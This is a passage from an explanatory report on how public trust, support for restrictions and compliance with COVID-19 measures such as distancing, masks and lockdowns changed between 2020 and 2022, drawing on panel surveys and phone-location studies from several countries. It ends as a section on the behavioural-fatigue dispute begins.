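Earlier rallies usually faded within a year. John F. Kennedy's approval rose from 61% to 76% after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and was back at 61% by the following June. Satherley and colleagues cite research that found the gains after terrorist attacks lasted between 8 and 20 weeks.

In New Zealand as a whole, satisfaction with the government was still above its earlier level five months after the announcement. Among Labour voters, it rose by 0.70 points and stayed up throughout. Among voters for the National Party, the centre-right opposition, it rose by 1.73 points but returned to its earlier level after about 60 days. National voters' support for the Labour Party also rose, but returned to its earlier level after about 29 days. Their satisfaction with the economy fell from 5.27 out of 10 just before the announcement to a low of 4.05 about 66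 days later.

Part of this difference may come from how the researchers grouped respondents. They used the party each person intended to vote for, or had voted for, in the October 2020 election, and many people gave that answer after the lockdown had begun. National supporters whom Ardern had won over permanently would by then have counted as Labour voters. The remaining National voters would be those whose support she had not kept, so their average would fall faster than the average for everyone who had supported National before the pandemic.

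Unlike satisfaction with the government, trust in politicians stayed higher for five months among both groups. National voters therefore appear to have gone back to disliking the government while keeping their new trust in politicians generally.

The decline is clear elsewhere, though its timing varies. In Sweden, approval of the government fell between April and September 2020. In Germany, researchers at the University of Oldenburg found that average political trust rose from 2.37 to 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 4 at the start of the pandemic, then fell considerably in its later phases. *Political trust formation during the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany* (Schulz, 2025) also reports a sharp fall in trust after the second round of a year-long, three-round survey.

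In England the rally was over by the autumn of 2020, according to *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* (Boehm, Boadu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers think news of a senior adviser's lockdown breach contributed. They asked a panel of smartphone users the same questions eight times between October 2020 and December 2021. The share who trusted the government "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to control the virus was lowest around the new year of 2021, at 27.7%, and highest in the second half of March 2021, at 44.0%. The table shows all eight rounds, but its figures differ slightly from these two because they leave out people who answered "don't know".

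| Survey dates | Situation in England | Trusted the government to control the virus |
|---|---|---|
| 14–22 October 2020 | Restrictions vary by area | 29% |
| 12–23 November 2020 | Second national lockdown | 31% |
| 28 December 2020 – 6 January 2021 | Cases very high, third lockdown about to begin | 29% |
| 1–15 February 2021 | Third lockdown, vaccination under way | 40% |
| 15–31 March 2021 | Cases low, restrictions starting to ease | 45% |
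| 1–18 July 2021 | Last legal limits about to end, cases rising | 36% |
| 31 August – 13 September 2021 | Legal limits on social contact lifted | 38% |
| 25 November – 13 December 2021 | Omicron arrives, some rules return | 32% |

In England, trust in the government rose by about half within three months, in the middle of a long lockdown, and then fell most of the way back. A rally wearing off would not explain that rise, since it would produce only a decline. Boehm and colleagues attribute the rise to the vaccination campaign, falling cases and a lockdown that most people wanted, and the later fall partly to the decision to lift restrictions while cases were climbing. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers fitted them to eight data points after the fact, and several things changed between any two survey rounds.

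The level of trust is less certain than the changes in it. Only 873 of the original 1,899 participants answered all eight times, and the sample was younger and better educated than the population. It probably also underrepresented Conservative supporters, who trusted the Conservative government far more than others did. But the figures follow the same 873 people, so a changing sample can't explain the swings in trust.

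### Whether the rally caused compliance

In the United States and Britain, some of the early change in behaviour came before the lockdowns, so a jump in support when leaders announced the lockdowns can't have caused that part of the change.

The jump could still have helped keep people at home afterwards. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of the research, reports that people who trusted more also complied more. In the 2021 round of their New Zealand survey, Satherley and colleagues asked people whether they were willing to follow all official COVID-19 guidelines strictly. The odds of agreeing (the chance that someone agrees divided by the chance that they don't) were 7.7 times as high for people fully satisfied with the government as for people completely dissatisfied, with other attitudes and characteristics held equal. The ratio for trust in science was 11.3.

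These are correlations between answers in the same questionnaire. People who already think the guidelines are sensible will probably approve of the government that issued them, so willingness may lead to approval as much as approval leads to willingness. The question also measured willingness rather than behaviour, and agreeing is easy when few rules are in force.

Trust may make people less careful. The early review cites a cross-national study in which people who trusted their government more saw the virus as less of a risk. In the Italian panel, people whose trust in institutions had risen more felt more in control of their lives, and people who felt more in control were less anxious six months later. The combined effect on anxiety was only about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of added trust. But if fear was keeping people at home, a rise in support that calmed them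 would have slightly reduced compliance.

Willingness to comply also lasted longer than the rally in support for the government. National voters' extra satisfaction with the government disappeared within about two months of the announcement, yet in the 2021 survey 88% of them said they would follow the guidelines, compared with 97% of Labour voters. The nine-point difference suggests that attitudes to the government had some effect on willingness.

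In England, support for restrictions was high when trust was at its lowest. A January 2021 YouGov poll cited by Boehm and colleagues found that 85% of the public supported the new lockdown and 77% thought it had come too late. Across the eight rounds of their own survey, about half of all answers were that the government's measures did not go far enough. Only 18% of those who gave that answer trusted the government to control the virus, compared with 76% of those who thought the measures were about right. Much of the distrust therefore came from people who wanted stricter rules. Boehm and colleagues suggest that such people may take more precautions than a lax government asks of them, whether or not they trust it.

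## What declined, what held and what rose between 2020 and 2022

During 2020, people in most countries gradually went back to meeting each other, while more of them wore masks. Hand-washing changed little. In some places, support for the restrictions fell less than distancing did. In the Netherlands, support rose and fell with the outbreak through 2021 and early 2022.

### Distancing and masks around the world

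Petherick and colleagues assembled the widest record, combining 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected from April to late November 2020, with phone-location records from 124 countries through 10 December. The surveys come from ten European countries, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, so only the phone records cover poor countries.

The researchers counted days from each country's first compulsory domestic restriction and used the first 30 days as the baseline. Because their model adjusts for how strict the rules were, a fall in distancing means people kept apart less than they had under equally strict rules in the first 30 days.

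| Behaviour | Change after 5–6 months | Change in the last period measured |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Time spent at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and places of recreation (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |

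The last period is the eighth month for the surveys and the ninth for the phone records.

In the surveys, the combined distancing score fell by 15% at its lowest, from about 4.2 out of 5 to about 3.6. In the phone records, 44% of the initial rise in time at home and 46% of the initial drop in visits had reversed by the same point. The phone figures are larger partly because they are shares of the change from normal life, while the 15% is a share of a questionnaire score. People were still keeping up more than half of their first month's distancing by the phone measure.

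The decline slowed over time. In *Flagging vs. rising adherence*, her own account of the research, Petherick describes mobility rising gradually while rules were still strict, then levelling off well below its pre-pandemic level. Late in the year, distancing regained 15 to 19% of what it had lost. Adjusting also for rising deaths, the weather and web searches for COVID reduces that recovery to 5 to 13%. The decline is less sensitive to these adjustments and remains 12% in the surveys and about 35% in the phone records.

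Rules loosened over time, so a model can easily confuse the effect of looser rules with the effect of time. In their strictest test, Petherick and colleagues attributed to the rules all the variation that either the rules or time could explain, and found that time still predicted what was left. The test can't account for enforcement, which nobody recorded consistently across countries. If police fined fewer people in August than in April under an identical rule, the model would count the result as falling compliance.

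Distancing declined in every region and at every level of national income. After five to six months, visits to shops and places of recreation had risen by 21.5 points in high-income countries and 14.7 in low-income ones. But people in low-income countries had initially cut their visits by 16 points less, so they had less distancing to give up. The late recovery in distancing was less uniform. Time at home rebounded only in Europe, and lower-middle-income countries showed no rebound on either phone measure.

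In the 14 surveyed countries, women initially distanced more than men, and people over 60 more than people under 31. Distancing then declined at much the same pace in all these groups. It declined slightly less among people with chronic illnesses than among others.

Mask wearing rose by nearly half, increasing throughout the period. This was more than would be expected from the spread of mask rules. Some of the early rise probably came from shops restocking masks, but the increase continued long after that.

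Surveys in sub-Saharan Africa also found people mixing more. *Adherence to COVID-19 preventive measures in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that the share of respondents who had attended a gathering of ten or more people rose from 12.7% to 39.4% between two periods in the pandemic's first year. Visits to markets rose much less, from 55.7% to 63.3%, because most people had never stopped going. These figures don't adjust for the rules in force, so they show how much people mixed rather than how well they complied.

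### The United States and Hong Kong

*Change in Reported Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Crane, Shermock and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,705 adults in the United States through 16 survey rounds between 1 April and 24 November 2020. Kim and colleagues telephoned 725 people in Hong Kong in late March and reached 403 of them again in December. The table shows both sets of results. Its American figures for single behaviours come from a University of Washington summary of the US study.

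| Behaviour | Place | Spring 2020 | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a mask | United States | 39% | 89% |
| Staying home except for essentials or exercise | United States | 80% | 41% |
| No close contact outside the household | United States | 64% | 38% |
| No visitors at home | United States | 80% | 58% |
| Avoiding restaurants | United States | 87% | 66% |
| Wearing a mask | Hong Kong | 96.5% | 100% |
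| Frequent hand-washing | Hong Kong | 92% | 92% |
| Avoiding international travel | Hong Kong | 82% | 77% |
| Avoiding social gatherings | Hong Kong | 81% | 71% |
| Avoiding public places and transport | Hong Kong | 53% | 28% |

Crane and colleagues also combined 16 behaviours into an index from 0 to 100. It fell from 70.0 in early April to the high 50s in June and was 60.1 in late November, so nearly all the decline came in the first two or three months. The index would have fallen further if mask wearing had not risen. If all 16 behaviours count equally, the other 15 fell by about 14 points on average, compared with 10 for the index as a whole.

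*Social distancing in America* found the same early drop in a separate set of surveys. Distancing fell between May and June 2020 in all seven situations covered, then didn't change between June and July. It fell most with friends and family and least during grocery shopping.

According to USC Mann, a pharmacy school at the University of Southern California, the American index adjusts for people's characteristics and for new cases in their state, but rules aren't on its list of adjustments. Some of the fall in staying home from 80% to 41% must therefore come from states lifting their stay-at-home orders. The figures for mask wearing, by contrast, may overstate willingness. The survey asked what people had done in the past seven days, so, as Crane points out in Medical Xpress (2021), someone who wore a mask only because the supermarket required it would still count as wearing one.

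Hong Kong offers a better comparison because the government tightened its distancing rules shortly before both survey rounds. There were 24 to 65 new cases a day during the first round and 53 to 109 during the second, in December. People avoided public places far less in the second round, even though the danger, measured by cases, was somewhat greater. By then 42% were using public places and transport as much as before the pandemic, though 20% had never cut back. Kim and colleagues' sample is small and better educated than the city's population, but looser rules can't easily explain the drop in avoidance.

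### How an average hides individual paths

Suppose 100 people each score 6 out of 7 for following the rules. If 20 of them later give up almost entirely and drop to 2, while the other 80 stay at 6, the average falls to (80 × 6 + 20 × 2) ÷ 100 = 5.2. The average would also fall to 5.2 if all 100 people dropped by 0.8.

A government that sees only the average can't tell which has happened, and the two cases call for different responses. In the first, 80 people are already doing what the government asks. Stricter rules would add to their burden and might not change what the other 20 do. It would be better to find out what those 20 have in common. If they can't afford to stay home, the government can pay them to, and if they doubt the danger, someone they listen to may be able to persuade them. In the second case, everyone has stopped following some part of the rules, perhaps the same awkward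 part, so it makes more sense to change that part or explain it again to everyone.

Surveys that draw a new sample each time can distinguish these two cases if the researchers publish the spread of scores along with the average, but only a panel can show who changed.

In Hong Kong, 92% of respondents washed their hands frequently in both survey rounds, but they were not all the same people. Kim and colleagues surveyed the same group twice and found that 4.7% of them had lapsed from washing frequently to doing so occasionally or never. About as many others must have taken it up. A survey with a new sample each round would have found no change. Lapses were more common for distancing, at 18% for avoiding gatherings and 31% for avoiding public places. In each case, the share of people who did so frequently fell by less than that, because some people took up the habit.

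Wright, Steptoe and Fancourt (2022), in *Trajectories of Compliance With COVID-19 Related Guidelines*, studied individual paths in Britain on a much larger scale. They used answers from 50,851 adults between April 2020 and February 2021 to the question "Are you following the recommendations from authorities to prevent spread of Covid-19?", on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone in the analysis had answered at least three times. A statistical method called latent class growth analysis then looked for a small number of typical curves and estimated which one each person's answers fitted best. It found four:

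- 32.8% kept up high compliance throughout.
- 28.7% and 24.0% followed two similar curves, which started high, dipped over the summer of 2020 and returned to roughly their old level in the second wave.
- 14.6% dropped sharply during the first lockdown and rose again in the second wave, but not all the way.

The British case falls between the two cases in the invented example. About one person in seven accounts for the lasting decline, and even they still scored around 5 out of 7 in February 2021. For more than half of the sample, scores fell and then recovered.

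People in the group with the lasting decline tended to be younger, healthier, more willing to take risks, and lower in empathy and conscientiousness. Crowded housing made little difference.

The summer dip in compliance is a little surprising, because respondents were asked about following the recommendations in place at the time, and these were less demanding in the summer than in either lockdown. Compliance may have dipped because people found the frequently changing rules hard to follow.

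These shares probably overstate how well the public complied. The participants had volunteered for a study about COVID-19, more than two thirds of them had degrees, and those who complied more were more likely to keep answering. Weighting corrected for education and age, but it can't correct for other ways in which people who join such a study differ from the public. The number of groups was also partly a judgement. Wright and colleagues tried between two and seven and chose four because additional groups looked much like the existing ones.

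Other studies that sorted people in this way got very different numbers. Taylor, Rachor and Asmundson (2022), in *Who develops pandemic fatigue?*, put only 8% of 5,812 American and Canadian adults in a group whose distancing had progressively declined over the past year, and 92% in a group that had kept it up. In *Beyond what meets the eye*, which followed 1,984 people, 54% were on a "high and decreasing" path for distancing while it was compulsory, 41% stayed high and 6% were low throughout. The numbers differ partly because the studies count different things as a decline. A person who goes from always keeping a distance to usually doing so is on a decreasing path, but might well say she still follows the guidelines. None of these percentages is a good estimate of how many people "gave up", but the British study at least shows how far each group fell.

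### Whether support wore out

Support for restrictions and compliance with them can change at different speeds. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* (De Wit, de Ridder and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a Johns Hopkins survey panel, 89% of American adults supported social distancing in April 2020, 79% in July and 78% in November. Medical Xpress' *Surveys find strong support for COVID mitigation measures over time* (2021) likewise reports that most declines came between April and July and that support was stable after that. Respondents were asked about masks and contact tracing only in July and November, and support for both held steady between those rounds.

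Americans' support for distancing and their actual distancing fell in the same months and then levelled off together. Support dropped by only 11 points, while the share avoiding close contact dropped by 26 and the share staying home by 39. By November many Americans must have approved of distancing without doing much of it. The comparison is rough, since "social distancing" in a question about support can mean something much milder than staying home.

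In their own study, De Wit and colleagues tested whether support declines over time, using twelve rounds of a Dutch survey between April 2020 and May 2021. The 54,010 participants took part in four rounds on average and rated their support for the measures then in force on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers ignored changes smaller than 0.2 points, because in a sample this large even trivial differences are statistically significant.

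Average support for every measure stayed above the midpoint of the scale throughout. Support for testing, quarantine and not shaking hands hardly changed. Support for masks rose by 0.27 points during the autumn of 2020 and later lost about half of that gain. Support fell mainly for rules that kept people from seeing each other or travelling. By May 2021 it had dropped by 0.31 points for limits on social contact, such as avoiding crowds and working from home, by 0.49 for not travelling abroad and by 0.74 for limits on visitors at home. Support for personal hygiene fell by just 0.20.

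The drop for visitors had been 1.14 one round earlier, so support recovered by 0.4 points within a few weeks. These figures are hard to compare because the permitted number of visitors changed repeatedly, between one and six a day, and the wording of the question changed with it, and a limit of one visitor is harder to approve of than a limit of six.

Young people's support for limits on contact and visitors started lower and fell further. On average over the year, 16- to 24-year-olds rated the limit on visitors 0.84 points lower than people over 70 did. They supported hygiene measures and not shaking hands more than the over-70s did, so they weren't against precautions in general.

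A small British panel study that De Wit and colleagues cite found a similar pattern. It surveyed 212 people in June 2020 and 150 in December, who rated restrictions from −5 (strong opposition) to +5 (strong support). Support for closing pubs and banning public gatherings stayed high, averaging above 3. Average support for restricting funeral attendance and visits to terminally ill hospital patients fell from between 1 and 3 in June to between −0.5 and 1 in December.

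Support for some restrictions fell in the first year, chiefly for those that separated people from friends and family. De Wit and colleagues conclude that there was no general decline in support, and their figures support this, though their volunteers may have favoured the measures more than the Dutch public as a whole.

### When support and compliance parted

The second Dutch study extends the evidence to March 2022. Gootjes and colleagues compared support and compliance for five behaviours in six rounds, twelve weeks apart, starting at the end of 2020. The rounds covered the winter wave of 2020–21, the quieter summer that followed, a new surge in November 2021 and the lifting of most rules in early 2022.

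| Behaviour | Support | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping 1.5 metres apart | Fell until September 2021, rose in November, fell by March 2022 | Low and falling, with a brief rise in November 2021 |
| Wearing a mask on public transport | Same pattern | High, slipping slightly |
| Avoiding crowded places | Fell until September 2021, rose in November | High, slipping slightly |
| Staying home with symptoms | Fell until September 2021, rose in November, fell by March 2022 | Lower in November 2021 than at the start, higher again by March 2022 |
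| Getting tested with symptoms | Rose during 2021 | Rose throughout |

Support and compliance moved together for testing, which became much easier once people could do it at home. For distancing, both rose during the November surge and fell afterwards. Support for masks on public transport rose and fell with the outbreak, but people kept wearing them, probably because others could see whether they did and staff checked. Between November 2021 and March 2022, support for the rule on staying home with symptoms fell, while compliance with it rose.

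Gootjes and colleagues followed the same people over time, so they could separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. People who were generally more supportive were also generally more compliant, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.57 depending on the behaviour. For distancing and avoiding crowds, people who were more supportive than usual for them in one round generally complied more than usual in the next, and compliance also predicted later support. For masks, testing and staying home with symptoms, there was mostly no link in either direction. A poll showing strong support for a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether people will follow it, especially when following it depends on having sick pay or a test to hand.

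Franzen and Wöhner (2021), in *Fatigue during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that support for the restrictions and compliance with them were high among 400 students in Bern during Switzerland's first lockdown and substantially lower during the second. Students are a special case, since few were in much danger and the restrictions took away much of their social lives.

Good evidence about compliance gets scarcer after 2020. *Factors associated with adherence to preventive measures against COVID-19* reports that adherence in Bahrain fell from 93.4% in February 2020 to 77.2% in August 2021, and from 89.5% to 59.6% among the youngest respondents. But people appear to have given both answers in August 2021, so the February 2020 figures rely on their memory of how they behaved 18 months earlier.

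It is hard to tell why support had fallen by the last Dutch round, in March 2022. Gootjes and colleagues attribute the fall to an improving situation, but they also note that hospital admissions were still high when the government relaxed its rules. People may have been responding to a milder variant and to vaccination, or they may have taken the end of the rules as a sign that the danger had passed.

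## Falling danger, mounting costs and restrictions without a known end

People can stop following a rule without growing tired of it. If the danger falls or the rule becomes more burdensome, someone who weighs the two the same way as before may decide differently. This may explain much of the decline in compliance in 2020 and 2021.

### A simple rule for when people comply

Suppose a person complies in a given week if

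p × L + a ≥ c

Here p is how much complying that week lowers her chance of infection, and L is how bad an infection would be for her. The term a is the weight she gives to protecting others and to doing what people around her expect, and c is the burden of complying that week. The units are invented.

Let L = 1,000, a = 4 and c = 10. When the virus is common and staying home lowers her risk by 1 percentage point, the left side is 1,000 × 0.01 + 4 = 14. That is more than 10, so she stays home. When the virus is rare and staying home lowers her risk by only 0.2 points, the left side is 2 + 4 = 6, so she goes out, even though her character and patience haven't changed. She switches at p = (c − a) ÷ L = 0.6%, and she will stay home again once p rises above that.

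| Situation | Value of p at which she starts to comply |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.6% |
| Fewer people around her comply, so a falls to 2 | 0.8% |
| Staying home becomes harder, so c rises to 14 | 1% |
| A vaccine makes infection milder, so L falls to 200 | 3% |
| The rule asks only for a mask, so c is 3 | She complies at any risk |

People with different values of L stop staying home at different times. An old man with L = 5,000 and the same a and c would still stay home at 0.2%. This fits the Dutch contact survey of June 2020, in which people in their seventies were still avoiding far more contacts than people in their twenties.

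If falling danger were the only cause of the decline, compliance should return in full when the danger returns. If costs have also mounted, or people have come to see infection as less serious, the same danger should restore only part of that compliance. If people simply wear out, compliance should keep falling regardless of the danger. Because the rule has four quantities that can change, it can be made to fit almost any trend after the fact, so it is informative only where researchers measured some of those quantities separately.

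### Whether caution returned with the virus

Dutch support for the restrictions fits the prediction fairly well. In the surveys that Gootjes and colleagues analysed, support broadly followed hospital admissions and the stringency index, while compliance followed them less closely. In Britain, more than half of the people Wright and colleagues studied complied less in the summer of 2020, but their compliance recovered in the second wave.

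These recoveries may have been responses to the rules, because governments tightened restrictions as infections rose. According to *The impact of control and mitigation strategies during the second wave*, Italians reported fewer close contacts outside the home after their government closed venues and imposed curfews in late October 2020, and the effect was smaller in Spain.

Changes in deaths explain only a small part of the worldwide decline in distancing, since most of the decline remained after Petherick and colleagues adjusted for those changes.

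Lazio, the region around Rome, offers a cleaner test because the official rule didn't change: in 2021 and early 2022, people in Italy had to stay at least 1 metre apart in public. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* reports ten survey rounds in which residents said how far apart they expected others to stand in a supermarket queue. Between June and August 2021, weekly deaths in the region fell from 74 to 7, and the expected distance fell from 103 to 95 cm. Deaths then rose to 25 a week by mid-October and 123 by early February. Yet the expected distance kept falling until mid-November, when it reached 92 cm, and never returned to a metre.

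People in Lazio still believed that others thought one should keep more than a metre away, but they no longer expected others to do it, which probably reduced the pressure to do it themselves. In the rule, a had fallen, so the same level of danger produced less caution. Vaccination may also explain some of this, and the survey measured what people expected of others rather than how far apart people stood.

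### How dangerous people thought the virus was

Early in the pandemic, participants in the panel study *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic* thought infection was more likely in rounds when the virus was more common than usual where they lived. On average, their perceived risk fell from March to May 2020 and rose again by August.

Over a longer period, people's perceived chance of infection and their fear of it diverged. *Are you afraid of COVID‐19?* followed people in the United Kingdom through the first two years of the pandemic. The table shows average scores for the roughly 3,000 who answered every time.

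| Belief | Start | 3 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection (0–3) | 1.51 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 1.54 |
| Fear of COVID-19 (0–13) | 8.68 | 6.71 | 6.66 | 5.99 | 5.15 |
| Ability to avoid catching it (0–4) | not asked | 2.35 | 2.55 | 2.26 | 2.00 |

After two years, people thought infection was as likely as at the start, but their fear had fallen by about two fifths. They also felt less able to avoid the virus than a year earlier. This affects p, the risk that a precaution removes, which can be small even when the virus is everywhere. If someone expects to catch it whatever she does, she has no selfish reason to stay home.

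People in Hong Kong also came to see COVID-19 as less serious. *Psychobehavioral Responses and Likelihood of Receiving COVID-19 Vaccines during the Pandemic* reports that the share of respondents who considered COVID-19 serious fell from 97.4% to 77.2% over five survey rounds, while its measure of how likely people thought they were to survive an infection rose from 18.6% to 67.2%. About four fifths of the respondents were under 45, and people of that age were always very likely to survive, so much of the change looks like people correcting an exaggerated fear. A similar change in beliefs could explain why the people Kim and colleagues surveyed in Hong Kong avoided public places less in December 2020 than in March, even though there were more cases in December.

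Researchers disagree about how much of the decline in fear was due to familiarity. *The impact of vaccination upon dental clinic avoidance* found that people became less afraid and felt less vulnerable to infection between the start of the pandemic and the arrival of vaccines. It attributes this to habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. But vaccines also gave people a good reason to be less afraid, so a fall in fear alone can't show habituation.

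A Taiwanese study, *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?*, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared two surveys, the second taken during an outbreak. In the second, people were more worried but considered the disease less severe and were less willing to take precautions. The researchers attribute the drop in willingness to vaccination. They reject habituation because people who had got used to the virus should have worried less. Their results fit a fall in L, with people expecting to catch the virus but not to suffer much from it.

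### Costs that build up

A precaution can be harder to bear in its tenth week than in its first. Suppose the waiter who loses £400 a week by staying home has £1,600 in savings. He lives on the savings for four weeks, but in the fifth he can't pay his rent, although he has lost the same £400 as in every other week. If c then rises from 10 to 20, he goes back to work even when staying home would still lower his risk by a full percentage point, because 14 is less than 20. Replacing his wages would keep him at home, but it might not if he were simply worn out.

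Loneliness and stress may also accumulate. *Mental, Physical and Socio-Economic Status of Adults Living in Spain* cites research showing that the effects of confinement grow the longer it lasts. In a study of 129 people in Canada during the earlier SARS outbreak, symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress became more common with longer confinement.

Martinez-Garcia, Rabasa and colleagues (2021) examined both kinds of cost in Spain in *Key factors affecting people's unwillingness to be confined during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which cites that Canadian study. They used 109,515 answers to an online survey that asked people from April to September 2020 how long they were willing to be confined. They compared only the two extremes, the 7,887 people who would not accept a single day and the 12,167 who would accept six months or more. The table shows the share of these two groups combined who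 would not accept a day, by how hard the pandemic had hit them.

| Reported impact | Economic | Psychological |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 25% |
| Mild | 53% | 47% |
| Severe | 65% | 60% |

A "mild" economic impact included losing a job or all of one's savings, and a "severe" one meant being unable to pay for food or housing. High levels of loneliness, anxiety or sadness counted as a severe psychological impact. Psychological impact best predicted unwillingness at the beginning, and economic impact did at the end, as we would expect if people's savings were running out.

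The willing share of the two groups fell from 85.8% in early April to 60.0% in mid-May and 55.4% in the summer. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues call this pandemic fatigue, but Spain's first wave had also subsided by then, and people have less reason to agree to six months at home when few are ill. The comparison also leaves out the four fifths of respondents whose answers fell between those of the two groups. Because the survey was anonymous and didn't follow individuals, it can't show that hardship changed anyone's mind.

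### Lockdowns that went on longer than people expected

If every week of a lockdown were equally burdensome, a person using the rule would make the same decision about week 40 as about week 1. People's dislike of long lockdowns therefore suggests that they expect the weekly burden to grow, or that they judge a policy by its total burden.

Gollwitzer, Platzer and colleagues surveyed 14,433 people in Germany between 1 and 5 April 2020 for *Public acceptance of Covid-19 lockdown scenarios* (2021). Each person rated five possible lockdowns from 1 to 6, first on whether the strategy was right and then on whether they would comply. The averages below are calculated from the study's model estimates.

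| Scenario | Right strategy | Would comply |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules until 20 April | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Strict curfew until 20 April | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Current rules until 31 January 2021 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Stricter rules until at least 31 January 2021 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Rules that tighten and relax with infections, at least until 2021 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

People disliked any change from the current plan. Beyond that, a longer lockdown lowered approval by 0.72 points and willingness to comply by 0.83, while stricter rules lowered them by only 0.15 and 0.11. Gollwitzer and colleagues conclude that a lockdown's length matters far more than its strictness. But the lengths they compared were less than three weeks and about ten months, and an extra month might have mattered less than a curfew did. The effects were small, with length accounting for 2 to 3% of the variation in answers. The sample was also more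 educated than the population, with 49% holding a higher-education degree compared with 18%.

Respondents disagreed sharply, which the averages don't show. About 44% accepted the current rules but rejected anything longer or stricter. Another 23% would accept even a curfew if it ended soon, and 14% were lukewarm about most options but rejected a curfew. The remaining 19% wanted long or strict measures and thought the current plan was too lenient. This last group included 25% of people at high risk from the virus, compared with 16% of others, as the rule predicts for people with a large L.

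Governments seldom knew how long their restrictions would have to last. Germany extended its restrictions about every two weeks from late March to early June 2020, according to *Psychological Impact of Corona Lockdown in Germany*. Announcing a long lockdown at the start risked making people give up early, while announcing a short one and then extending it risked disappointing them repeatedly.

*Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, 2023) studied that disappointment in Italy. The Italian lockdown began on 9 March 2020 and was due to end on 3 April. On 1 April the government extended it to 13 April, and on 10 April it extended it again to 3 May. Briscese and colleagues ran three surveys of about 900 people each, in mid-March, early April and late April. They reminded respondents of the official end date and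 asked when they expected the lockdown to end. Respondents then said whether they would isolate more, less or as much as they already did if the lockdown were extended by a few weeks, by a few months or indefinitely, with the three scenarios presented in random order.

Most people would have carried on as before in every case, but 12.4% would have isolated less if the extension lasted a few weeks, and 19.5% if it was indefinite. The ratio of people who would isolate less to people who would carry on was 1.5 times as high when the extension was longer than they expected as when it matched their expectations. When it was much longer, the ratio was 2.0 times as high, or 2.7 times among people who had believed the official end date. Extensions shorter than people expected made almost no difference, so a government can't easily make up for an unexpectedly long extension with an unexpectedly short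 one.

Briscese and colleagues could randomise the order of the extensions but not what people expected. Someone who expected the lockdown to end soon may also have thought the virus less serious and been more willing to go out anyway. The results changed little when the researchers adjusted for how many precautions people already took, whether they lived in a badly hit region and, in the first survey, how much they feared falling ill. This makes it less likely that differing views of the virus explain the results, though the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour.

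Phone records fit the results. Italians kept their distance after the first extension but came closer together after the second. In March, only 2.8% had expected the lockdown to end on the official date, so few can have been surprised when it didn't. By late April, nearly 40% expected the latest date to hold. But the improving weather or falling cases could also have brought people outdoors.

Briscese and colleagues recommend that governments say from the start that they may extend a measure, and name the indicators they will use to decide. They didn't test this advice, but the German survey gives it some support. Willingness to comply was 0.74 points higher for rules that tightened and relaxed with infections than for fixed rules of the same length and strictness. But respondents may have preferred the flexible rules partly because they offered breaks.

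### When caution hides the danger

When a precaution works, people see less evidence that they need it. Suppose the weekly risk of infection falls from 1% to 0.2% when everyone stays home. A woman who sees hardly anyone ill wrongly concludes that the virus was never much of a threat, because the risk is low only while people stay home.

But she might go out even if she understood this. While others stay home, she can lower her risk by at most 0.2 percentage points by staying home too, which is below the 0.6% at which she would comply. If everyone reasons this way and goes out, the risk climbs back towards 1% and they all stay home again. Because of this public-good problem, infections can come in waves even if nobody is tired or has misjudged anything.

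Most people in the Hong Kong surveys seemed to understand what their caution was achieving. Depending on the round, 87 to 93% thought they would be likely to catch the virus without precautions, but only 19 to 42% thought so with the precautions then in place. However, the surveys prompted them to imagine having no precautions, and they may not have done so when deciding whether to have dinner with a friend.

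De Wit and colleagues interpret the decline in Dutch support as people weighing the benefits of restrictions against the burdens. That would explain why support fell most for limits on visitors and among the young, who were in little danger and gave up a lot by not seeing friends. De Wit and colleagues didn't measure this weighing, so it is an inference from the pattern. They cite more direct evidence from a Swiss panel, in which support was higher among people who saw a greater health risk and lower among those who thought decision-makers paid too little attention to economic, educational and social harm.

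In the small British panel study that they cite, however, support was related to how much of a threat people thought the virus posed to the country, but not to the threat they saw to themselves or those close to them. For support, then, a may matter more than p × L. A young person who discovers that he is in little danger himself could remain supportive as long as he still thinks that others are in danger.

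Some researchers describe much the same reappraisal as fatigue. Lee, Qin and colleagues (2025) write in *Korean and Chinese citizens' pandemic fatigue and related factors* that pandemic fatigue arises when people get used to the pandemic, see less of a threat and judge that the costs of precautions outweigh it. But in their March 2023 survey of 4,000 people, perceived risk didn't reliably predict how tired of the pandemic people said they were. So being tired of a precaution seems to be different from deciding that it's no longer worth its cost.

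The argument that people misjudged the danger is strongest for the summer of 2020. Hardly anyone was immune, so infections stayed low largely because people remained cautious. Anyone who took the low numbers as proof that the virus had gone away was mistaken. By 2022, vaccines had made serious illness less likely whatever other people did, so most people had good reason to be less afraid. Even then, a young person who stopped isolating when ill could be right about his own risk and still infect someone more vulnerable.

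## The dispute over behavioural fatigue

People may also stop following a precaution because keeping it up has worn them out, even if they still think it worthwhile. Behavioural fatigue is the claim that this happens more the longer a measure lasts. The claim became famous in March 2020, when British officials gave it as a reason to delay strict restrictions. Behavioural scientists objected within days, and researchers still disagree about whether such fatigue exists.

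### How the idea entered British policy

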